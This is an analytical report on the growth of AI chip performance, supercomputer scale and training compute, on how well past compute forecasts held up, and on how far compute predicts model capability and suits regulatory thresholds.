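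Each trend covers only one kind of circuit, so neither includes the eightfold gain a developer got by switching from the V100's ordinary circuits at 32 bits to its Tensor Cores at 16 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two kinds of circuit in their analysis because they share limited space on the same chip.

The combined trend better describes what buyers of NVIDIA's chips gained. The separate trends are closer to what designers achieved without a change as large as the introduction of Tensor Cores, and this difference matters when extrapolating.

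Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, is much faster than either estimate. In the version that NVIDIA presented in 2024, speed rose from 19 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 × 10^12 for the B200 in 2024. That is about 1,000-fold in eight years, or 138% a year, with a doubling time of 0.8 years. But the speed for the P100 is for 16-bit numbers, and the speed for the B200 is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. If each halving of the bits and the use of sparsity doubles the speed, the increase breaks down as follows:

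| Source of the increase | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Shorter numbers, from 16 bits to 4 | 4 |
| Sparsity | 2 |
| First Tensor Cores, from the P100 to the V100 | 6.6 |
| Growth in dense 16-bit speed from the V100 to the B200 | 20 |
| Total | About 1,050 |

The 20-fold growth in the seven years after the V100 averages 53% a year. Without the move from one die to two, it would have been about tenfold, or 39% a year. Designers can't repeat most of the other gains, because numbers can't get much shorter than 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues also criticise the law for resting on only five GPUs or chip designs.

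### What a dollar buys

The longest records of progress in computing measure computing power per dollar instead of per chip. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the economist William Nordhaus each compiled such a series, going back to mechanical calculators and, in Nordhaus's case, to arithmetic by hand. Moore's law can't cover mechanical calculators, because they had no chips. Nordhaus found a sharp acceleration around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones.

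Speed per dollar also suits pooled computing, because a buyer can often replace one fast chip with several cheaper ones. However, the historical series measure general-purpose computing, so their growth rates are not directly comparable with those for 16-bit matrix arithmetic.

For NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that speed per dollar grew by 41% a year at 16 bits and 31% at 32 bits. Both rates are lower than those for speed per chip because chips became more expensive. The estimates use launch prices unadjusted for inflation and omit about a third of the GPUs, because NVIDIA seldom publishes prices for its best chips. Cottier and colleagues use a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year at 32 bits, or 38% (10^0.14 ≈ 1.38). They note that the rate would be higher with shorter number formats and Tensor Cores.

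A newer Epoch AI estimate, based on what buyers spent, is that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. The average is weighted by spending, so it can fall even when the main chips become better value. In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent $1.83 billion on H100s and H200s and $1.19 billion on chips outside NVIDIA's two main product lines. Those other chips offered more performance per dollar. In the next quarter, spending on H100s and H200s rose to $4.86 billion, and average performance per dollar fell by about 6%, although both of NVIDIA's main lines had become slightly better value.

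Averaging over several years also hides how uneven the growth was. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. A company that bought just before the switch got much less for its money than one that waited a year.

### The largest machines

The Top500 list has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Benhari and colleagues found that the speed of the top machine grew 1.45-fold a year from 1994 to 2023. Governments paid for most of these machines, and their budgets grew slowly.

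The Top500 list is a poor guide to AI computing. Companies have to volunteer their systems and run the test, which takes time away from paying work, and Chinese owners stopped taking part in 2022. The test also measures speed at 64 bits, which no longer indicates speed at the shorter formats that AI uses. Microsoft's Eagle is only 27% faster than Japan's Fugaku in the test, but almost seven times as fast at 8 bits, because Fugaku has no GPUs. NVIDIA has also given 64-bit arithmetic less space on recent chips, and the 64-bit speed of its leading GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022.

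Pilz and colleagues fitted a trend to 57 AI clusters that opened between January 2019 and March 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest at the time. The clusters' 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Speed per chip grew faster than in Epoch AI's general trend for chips, probably because the owners of leading clusters buy the leading chips. The speed of company-owned clusters grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for clusters owned by governments and universities.

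The cost of the hardware in these clusters grew 1.9-fold a year after inflation, while their speed grew 2.5-fold. Speed per dollar therefore grew about 1.3-fold a year, at the lower end of the estimates for chips. Most of the difference in growth between the Top500 leader and the leading AI clusters comes from how fast their owners increased spending.

### From Summit to Colossus

Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had about seven times as many chips as Summit, the leader in early 2019, and each was about eight times as fast at 16 bits:

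(200,000 ÷ 27,648) × (989 ÷ 125) ≈ 7.2 × 7.9 ≈ 57

Spread over the 6.2 years from January 2019 to March 2025, a 57-fold increase is only about 1.9-fold a year. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would have produced an increase of about 285-fold. (A footnote by Pilz and colleagues gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which would make Colossus less than six times as fast. This is a misprint for 3.5 × 10^18, the product of 27,648 chips and 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s.)

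The two rates differ because Summit was exceptionally large for its time. It opened in 2018, so it is not among the 57 systems in the fitted trend. Several other machines from 2017 and 2018 were also well above that trend, while many that entered the top ten in 2019 were much smaller, so the fitted line starts far below Summit. Pilz and colleagues are not sure whether the machines from 2017 and 2018 really were the largest until 2021 or whether their dataset is missing large machines from the years in between.

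The leaders in their dataset also show how much such a comparison depends on its end date:

| Date | Leading AI supercomputer | 16-bit speed, FLOP/s | Multiple of Summit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2019 | Summit, United States | 3.46 × 10^18 | 1 |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight, China | 5.95 × 10^18 | 1.7 |
| June 2022 | Frontier, United States | 1.44 × 10^19 | 4.2 |
| June 2024 | A Meta cluster, United States | 2.43 × 10^19 | 7.0 |
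| March 2025 | Colossus, United States | 1.98 × 10^20 | 57 |

In the five years to June 2024, the leading system's speed grew only about 1.5-fold a year, close to the long-term rate for the Top500. It then grew eightfold in nine months. A trend fitted to many systems is a better guide here because it is less sensitive to a single machine. Comparing only the leaders also means comparing machines built for different purposes, since Summit's owners built it for many kinds of science and xAI built Colossus for AI.

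The increase in computing power from Summit to Colossus came mostly from higher spending. Summit's hardware cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, while Colossus's cost an estimated $7 billion, or 35 times as much. Speed per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.6 in six years. The true improvement was probably larger, because Summit's owners reportedly got close to half off the price of their GPUs. The cost estimate for Colossus could also be wrong by a factor of three.

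The record has since risen to an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 (Epoch AI, 2026), about 430 times the capacity of Summit. That brings average growth since January 2019 to about 2.2-fold a year, although the Colossus 2 figure covers a whole data centre, which may hold more than one cluster.

### The largest training runs

Training compute has grown faster than clusters. Epoch AI finds that it has risen 4.4-fold a year since 2010. For the largest models from 2018 to 2024, Pilz and colleagues cite 4.2-fold a year (90% range 3.6 to 4.9). For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI gives about fivefold (range four to six). These ranges overlap, so the rates don't show that growth has sped up. Growth was about 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025. Grok 4 is the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

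The choice of models can change the measured growth trend. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Google DeepMind systems that play the board game Go, because most of their training compute went on simulated games. Including them would have made growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Even without them, the compute used in the largest runs grew more slowly after passing about 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to developers no longer being able to rely on small clusters and needing large, dedicated ones.

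Training compute grew faster than cluster performance mostly because training runs became longer. The performance of company-owned clusters, measured at each cluster's fastest numerical precision, grew about 3.0-fold a year, and the duration of the largest runs grew 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2-fold a year, the growth rate of training compute. Developers didn't have to use a larger share of each cluster to reach that rate. Throughout the period, the leading company clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest known runs required.

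Epoch AI has also divided the growth in training compute into its parts, using models that ranked among the ten largest at release. It fitted a separate trend to each part for models since 2018, then refitted each trend to 500 random resamples of the models to estimate the uncertainty. The last column shows the effect of each rate over six years.

| Part | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Over six years |
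| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 8× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 23× |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 13× |
| Product of the three | 3.65× | – | 2,300× |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 | 5,300× |

Speed per chip grows at the same rate as transistor counts under Moore's law, but this is a coincidence, because the rate depends on which chips developers used and on the period analysed. Starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the rate to 1.6-fold but hardly changes the other results.

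The product of the three rates is lower than the measured total, mostly because developers disclose different facts. One may publish the number of chips but not the training time, and another the reverse, so each trend covers a different set of models. Epoch AI checked this by multiplying the three values for each model that had all of them and fitting a trend to the results. This gave growth of 4.27-fold a year, statistically indistinguishable from the measured 4.17-fold, so the shortfall does not point to a large fourth cause.

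Utilisation is the obvious candidate for a smaller factor. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models, and the estimates rose about 1.1-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 1.2. Including this trend would raise the product to 4.0-fold, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample and effect were small. Utilisation can't contribute for long, since a rate of 30% that rose 1.1-fold a year would pass 100% within 13 years. The rates that developers reported for 2025 and 2026 show no clear rise.

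### Hardware progress, spending and patience

Epoch AI compares the three factors by their logarithms because training compute is their product. By this measure, more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth in training compute, longer training for a third, and faster chips for just over a quarter. Among the five largest models at any time, more chips account for almost half of the growth.

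Hardware progress is better measured by the computing power a fixed budget buys than by chip speed, because developers also paid more for each chip. The amount a fixed budget buys grew 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year in the estimates above, which would account for about 20% to 31% of the growth in training compute. Longer training accounted for a third, and the remaining 36% to 47% came from spending more on hardware.

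Calculations based on training cost attribute a somewhat larger share of compute growth to hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of the largest runs has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They count energy and the value the hardware loses during the run, not its full purchase price. For GPT-4, this comes to $40 million, while the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. If training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, compute per dollar of training cost rose 1.75-fold a year. Hardware and its more efficient use would then account for 39% of the growth, or between 26% and 52% given the uncertainty in costs. This share includes gains from shorter number formats, which a comparison of prices at 32 bits leaves out. Longer runs count as higher costs because they use up more of the hardware's value.

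Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Once runs reach that limit, training compute can keep rising at the same rate only if clusters grow faster or developers link more of them.

Spending is still rising much faster than hardware improves. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include research and serving users as well as training.

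## How well forecasts of training compute have held up

Most forecasts of training compute extend a past growth rate into the future. An influential early example, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is about 11.5-fold growth a year. Growth soon fell to less than half that rate. Later forecasts of four- to fivefold growth a year held up well until mid-2025, but since then developers have published too little to test them properly.

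### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI tracked the largest training runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have increased it sevenfold.

OpenAI counted operations where a paper gave enough detail and otherwise estimated compute from chip time, usually assuming 33% utilisation. AlexNet, which trained on two GPUs for five or six days, used 0.0058 petaflop/s-days by chip time and 0.0054 by operation count. OpenAI aimed for each figure to be accurate within a factor of two or three. Compute triples in about five months on OpenAI's trend, so even a threefold error would shift a model's place on it by only that long, and measurement errors can't explain why the trend failed.

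OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon. It considered absolute limits far away because the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. But if performance per dollar improved 1.4-fold a year and runs stayed the same length, continuing the trend would have required spending about eight times as much each year on hardware for the largest run. Starting from $5 million, that cost would have passed $1 trillion in under six years. Within two months of OpenAI's article, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable.

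Training compute fell behind the trend almost immediately. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that it doubled less than once in the three years after OpenAI's article, compared with about ten times in the three years before. Staying on the trend would have required a training run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated in *AI and Compute* that the trend predicted 20,000 petaflop/s-days for the largest model when GPT-3 came out in 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600. Their trend line reaches roughly 1 million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, and later models also fell far behind the trend when it is extended at the same rate.

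| Model | Trend line, FLOP | Estimated training compute, FLOP | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 6-fold |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 80-fold |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000-fold |

At constant prices, a training run on this trend would have cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that would be delayed only until May 2027. Lohn and Musser therefore expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already. The trend did break. They also expected AI progress to depend less on adding compute, but developers increased training compute about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

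Some of the early growth in training compute could happen only once. Until 2014, most of the models in OpenAI's series used between one and eight GPUs. A company can go from eight GPUs to 800 by buying more, but going from 20,000 to 2 million takes new data centres and power supplies. The series also ended with AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large run for its time, which made the trend line steeper.

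### Forecasts of four- to fivefold growth

In 2024, Epoch AI tested its estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year by extrapolating from GPT-3 to later models. The table applies the same method to Grok 4.

| Model | At 4-fold a year | At 5-fold a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
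| Grok 4, July 2025 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |

The first two results are weak evidence, because Epoch AI included both models in the data from which it calculated the growth rates. Grok 4 is a fairer test, because it was released after the data ended in May 2024. A forecaster in 2020 would have been much less certain, because in the data available before GPT-3, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Extrapolating at those rates would have given forecasts for March 2023 ranging from 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

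Forecasts still depend heavily on which models are counted. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, partly because they started small and were catching up with the largest models in other fields. For the ten largest language models, it grew only about fivefold a year after mid-2020. Five more years of 9.5-fold growth would give a 77,000-fold increase, while fivefold growth would give about 3,100-fold. Including the AlphaGo systems lowers the growth rate for the largest models since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year, which would reduce a five-year forecast by about 70%.

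Estimates of growth over short periods are even less reliable. Between February 2022 and May 2024, training compute for notable models grew an estimated 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 11.8.

A forecast can also get the growth rate roughly right and still miss a date. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. The first model to do so in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025. Its training compute was more than four times the threshold, so the assumed growth rate was closer to the truth than the missed date suggests.

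### Four limits on training by 2030

A trend can't show whether there will be enough electricity or chips for it to continue. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030. Epoch AI assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that one company could use 10% to 40% of the available power or chips for a single run.

| Limit | What might be available | Largest training run, FLOP |
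| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked American sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for training | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chip production. The forecast does not cover whether developers will choose to train at this scale, which would require companies to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

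The power calculation starts with Llama 3.1 405B. At 1,700 watts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, its roughly 16,000 chips needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is about 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it would need:

- **More efficient chips.** They would perform four times as many operations per watt.
- **Shorter numbers.** Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency.
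- **Longer training.** A run three times as long needs only a third of the power at any moment.

Together these give a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. The assumed gain from 8-bit numbers may be too high, because DeepSeek's chips were no faster at 8 bits than Meta's at 16. Without that gain, the run would need about 11 GW.

The forecast is still within reach. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's. To reach that size by the end of 2030, the largest training run would have to grow about threefold a year from July 2025, or about fourfold a year from October 2026 if nobody had trained a larger model by then.

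Chip production has grown fast enough to make power look like the tighter limit. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that number kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 780 million by the end of 2029, and Epoch AI's central estimate of 100 million for training would be only 13% of the total. But even if chips became 34% more efficient each year, running all 780 million would take roughly 350 GW, compared with the 477 GW that American power stations produced on average in 2023. Chip capacity is therefore unlikely to keep growing that fast.

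The assumption about how much computing capacity one company can use looks too high for now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and only about half of that went to research and development. Leading developers may have a larger share by 2030, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry as a whole.

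### How long a training run can last

The 2030 study's power estimate of 6 GW assumes that training runs will be longer than Llama's. If they stayed the same length, the estimate would be about 17 GW. But a developer that trains for too long ends up using old chips and methods, so beyond some length it would do better to start later.

Suppose a developer has to finish training at time T and can choose when to start, s. If the computing power it can afford grows at a continuous rate g, the size of the run is proportional to:

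(T − s) × e^(g × s)

A run that starts later has less time but can use a faster cluster. The run is largest when its length, T − s, equals 1/g. If performance per dollar grows 41% a year and the budget stays fixed, g is 0.34 and the best length is 2.9 years. If rising budgets let clusters grow 2.5-fold a year, the best length falls to 13 months. If better algorithms also halved the operations needed for a given result each year, the best length would be about seven and a half months.

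These results are rough because hardware improves with new chip releases every year or two, not continuously, and a company can put its cluster to other uses after training. Competition also gives developers reasons to finish sooner. Epoch AI considers runs longer than a year unlikely, mainly because developers will want to adopt better algorithms and training methods.

A nine-month limit on the length of training runs would soon affect forecasts of training compute. Run length has recently grown 1.4-fold a year, and at that rate a 100-day run would reach the limit in about three years, after becoming 2.7 times as long. If nothing else changed, training compute would then grow threefold a year instead of 4.2-fold. Five years of growth at the slower rate would multiply compute by 240 rather than 1,300.

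### The leading supercomputer in 2030

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends for AI supercomputers to June 2030. They forecast that the leading system would then have 2 million chips and need 9 GW of power, with hardware costing $200 billion.

Colossus 2 is an early test of the trend of power doubling every year. Starting from the 300 MW that Colossus needed in March 2025, the trend predicts about 850 MW by September 2026, when Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. However, the 946 MW covers only the computing equipment, while the 300 MW covers the whole site. At the PUE of 1.10 assumed earlier for Colossus, the whole Colossus 2 site would need about 1,040 MW, 23% more than the trend predicts.

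| Measure | Colossus, March 2025 | Trend for September 2026 | Colossus 2 | Forecast for June 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power, whole site | 300 MW | 850 MW | About 1,040 MW | 9 GW |
| 16-bit speed, FLOP/s | 2 × 10^20 | 8 × 10^20 | About 1.5 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^22 |
| AI chips | 200,000 | 400,000 | About 600,000, if each equals 2.5 H100s | 2 million |

Colossus 2 is ahead of the trend on all three measures, but the lead may not last. Epoch AI says in posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* that no data centre will have meaningfully more capacity until the second half of 2027. Yearly doubling would require about 1.5 GW by July 2027, so the same forecast could look too low in September 2026 and too high a year later. Epoch AI expects larger sites to bring the record back to the trend in late 2027 or early 2028.

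Pilz and colleagues think companies can probably get the chips and the money for the 2030 system, but doubt that they can get 9 GW of power in one place. That is as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies may instead spread training over several sites. In that case, the forecast for the largest single campus could be too high even if training compute stayed on trend.

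### Longer waits for new capacity

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted in 2025 that growth in training compute would slow because larger expansions take longer to plan and build. A developer can rent $30 million of chips almost immediately. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $300 billion investment might require a new advanced chip factory, which takes four to five. Investors also want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so longer projects delay their decisions.

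Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in computing capacity adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing capacity in 2025. If that grew 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. The five-year delay depends heavily on Epoch AI's assumption that delays accumulate. Adding just one year for each tenfold increase would delay the cluster by less than two years, because $1 trillion is less than 100 times $15 billion.

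Lead times can also be shorter than expected. xAI completed the first Colossus cluster in 122 days, although one to two years is more typical for a data centre of that size.

The predicted slowdown had not appeared in spending by early 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter, almost exactly the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected in February. The trend points to $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. This is a limited test of the projection, because the companies had already committed to many of these projects when Epoch AI made it.

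Epoch AI expected the slowdown to affect total capacity before it affected training runs, which could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers devoted a larger share of their chips to them. The public evidence suggests the opposite, since spending has kept rising but Epoch AI knows of no training run larger than Grok 4's in July 2025.

One reason may be that developers have used more of their capacity for experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before paying for a very large run. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Companies may also have carried out larger runs without outsiders knowing their size.

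### How many models will pass 10^26 FLOP

Regulators need to know how many models a threshold will cover. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest run each year, then assumed that other models would be smaller in roughly the same proportions as in the past. Its median forecast is 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The forecast for 2030 falls to 61 if investment levels off at $30 billion per cluster and only one or two developers keep up. It rises to 528 if AI attracts far more investment and more companies train very large models.

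Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, instead projected the world's total AI computing, assumed that 30% to 40% would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes. They forecast 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. Epoch AI's median forecast implies about 120 for the same date, which is within that range. But both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

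Both also predict that the count will grow faster each year, because a fixed threshold falls further behind the largest models. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run to date would give a much steadier count. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for such a threshold is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

Epoch AI's public list is too incomplete to show whether the forecasts are right. It stops in mid-2025, so it leaves out most of the models released in the second half of that year. It gives only two models a figure above 10^26 FLOP. Adding Grok 4 makes three, far fewer than the 10 forecast for 2026. However, Epoch AI gives no figure for eight other models on the list, all from OpenAI or Google. If all eight had passed the threshold, which is unlikely, the total would be 11.

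The counts also depend on which models are included. Epoch AI counts a model and its later versions once if they share an original training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are one model. A regulator that counted each version separately would get a higher number. The forecasts also cover only notable models, which excludes many smaller ones. Of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, only 156 counted as notable.

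### No estimates for the newest closed models

As of October 2026, there appeared to be no public estimate of the training compute of any closed frontier model released that year. If training compute had kept growing four- to fivefold a year since GPT-3, the largest run would by then have used between 2 × 10^27 and 8 × 10^27 FLOP. Without such estimates, nobody outside the companies can tell whether any run came close to that range.

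Epoch AI's capacity estimates suggest an upper limit on the size of OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it had used half of them for a single run of 100 days, at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, it could have performed about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Its actual runs were probably much smaller, since the final runs of released models took only about 7% of its computing budget in 2024.

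## How well compute predicts what AI systems can do

Forecasts of training compute are useful mainly if compute indicates what the resulting models can do. It does so fairly well for models built at about the same time with similar methods. Compute is a much weaker indicator when the models were built several years apart, because algorithms improve, or when some answer immediately and others reason at length first.

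### The case for compute

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs of different sizes. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. When developers increase parameters and data together, the loss falls along a smooth curve:

loss = floor + a ÷ C^b

C is training compute, the floor is the error that no amount of compute can remove, and a and b come from the experiments. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the error above the floor.

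Users care about a model's abilities rather than its loss, and loss predicts abilities less exactly than compute predicts loss. Scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. They stay near the bottom while the test is too hard, rise steeply, then level off near the top. A single benchmark therefore shows the effect of compute only over a limited range.

Meta's Llama 3 models provide a fairly clean test of how well compute predicts performance. Meta released eight text-only versions, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024, so their training methods should differ little. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fits a trend to their scores and uses it to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute for pre-training (the initial training on a large body of text). GPT-4.5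 did as well as the trend predicted, or better.

Epoch AI tested how accurately a model's compute can be inferred from its benchmark scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Scores can therefore usually distinguish a model from one with ten times its compute, but not from one with twice as much. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which scored like a model with 4.6 times its compute.

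*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) also finds that models trained with more compute score higher. However, the trend leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of their training compute.

The case for legal compute thresholds doesn't require compute to predict capability perfectly. Kumar and Manning point out that compute is easier to quantify than other inputs to AI development, which makes it useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends combining compute with other tools, such as tests of what a model can do.

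### Why the link weakens

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore likely to fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses her argument and describes several ways a model can become more capable with little or no extra training compute.

Developers can improve a model's results without increasing its training compute by using more computation when the model runs. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and have a program pick the best. Generating 10,000 tokens instead of 500 takes roughly 20 times as many operations, but the model's training compute stays the same. Developers can also distil a large model into a small one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute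 used for pre-training.

Better algorithms weaken the link even without these methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They model each score as:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The calculation doesn't use compute or release dates, so it doesn't assume the disputed relationship between compute and capability.

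On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60. GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released 16 months later, has a capability of 1.66. Epoch AI assumes that training GPT-4o mini took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, which is between a twentieth and half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Ranking the two models by compute alone would therefore wrongly place GPT-4 higher.

Progress over time also makes the correlation between compute and scores hard to interpret. Epoch AI notes that capabilities correlate strongly with both training compute and release date. Newer models tend to be trained with more compute, better algorithms and better data, so in a simple chart of scores against compute, the gains from all three look like gains from compute.

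Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But developers increased both reinforcement learning and the computation used to run the models within the same few months, so the data can't separate their effects. One of the paper's four performance measures, based on a set of unusual programming tasks, showed no acceleration.

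### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the effects of more computation and better algorithms. It is training compute multiplied by a factor for the improvement in algorithms since a reference date. If developers use four times as much compute as a year earlier, and better algorithms need only a third as many operations for the same result, effective compute has grown by:

4 × 3 = 12

The new model should be about as good as one trained with last year's algorithms and 12 times as much compute. This estimate assumes that the new algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If they saved two-thirds in small experiments but only one-third in the largest runs, effective compute for those runs would grow sixfold instead.

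*Training Compute Thresholds* describes effective compute as a highly promising measure for regulation. But its algorithmic factor has to be estimated by comparing models, and these estimates vary widely, whereas a regulator can calculate training compute from a company's records.

A common estimate, originally from Epoch AI, is that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Another recent estimate is about sixfold, with a wide range. The highest estimates are 16-fold to 60-fold. Ho and colleagues also find faster progress than earlier studies, although they describe their results as broadly consistent with those studies.

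The table shows the effect of each rate over five years if training compute also grew fourfold a year. The last column starts from the 1,700 years that one H100 would need to train GPT-4.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Algorithmic progress over five years | Growth in effective compute over five years | Time to match GPT-4 on one H100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 240× | 250,000× | 7 years |
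| 6× | 7,800× | 8 million× | 79 days |
| 16× | 1 million× | 1.1 billion× | 14 hours |
| 60× | 780 million× | 800 billion× | About a minute |

The highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of 3.2 million, far more than estimates of the number of chips could plausibly differ. The forecast in the bottom row is hard to believe, so a rate of 60-fold a year probably can't last for five years, even if it is correct for a shorter period.

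Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what earlier models could do. Developers can speed it up by training small models on the output of large ones, which doesn't necessarily help them build a better leading model. Estimates of catch-up progress can also depend on very few models. In an online discussion of such estimates, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, acknowledged that one trend line relied heavily on EXAONE 4.0, a model with only 1.2 billion parameters.

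Even the slowest of these rates would soon undermine a fixed legal threshold. An ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in five years, which is less than the 10^23 FLOP the European Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

### The biological-anchors forecast

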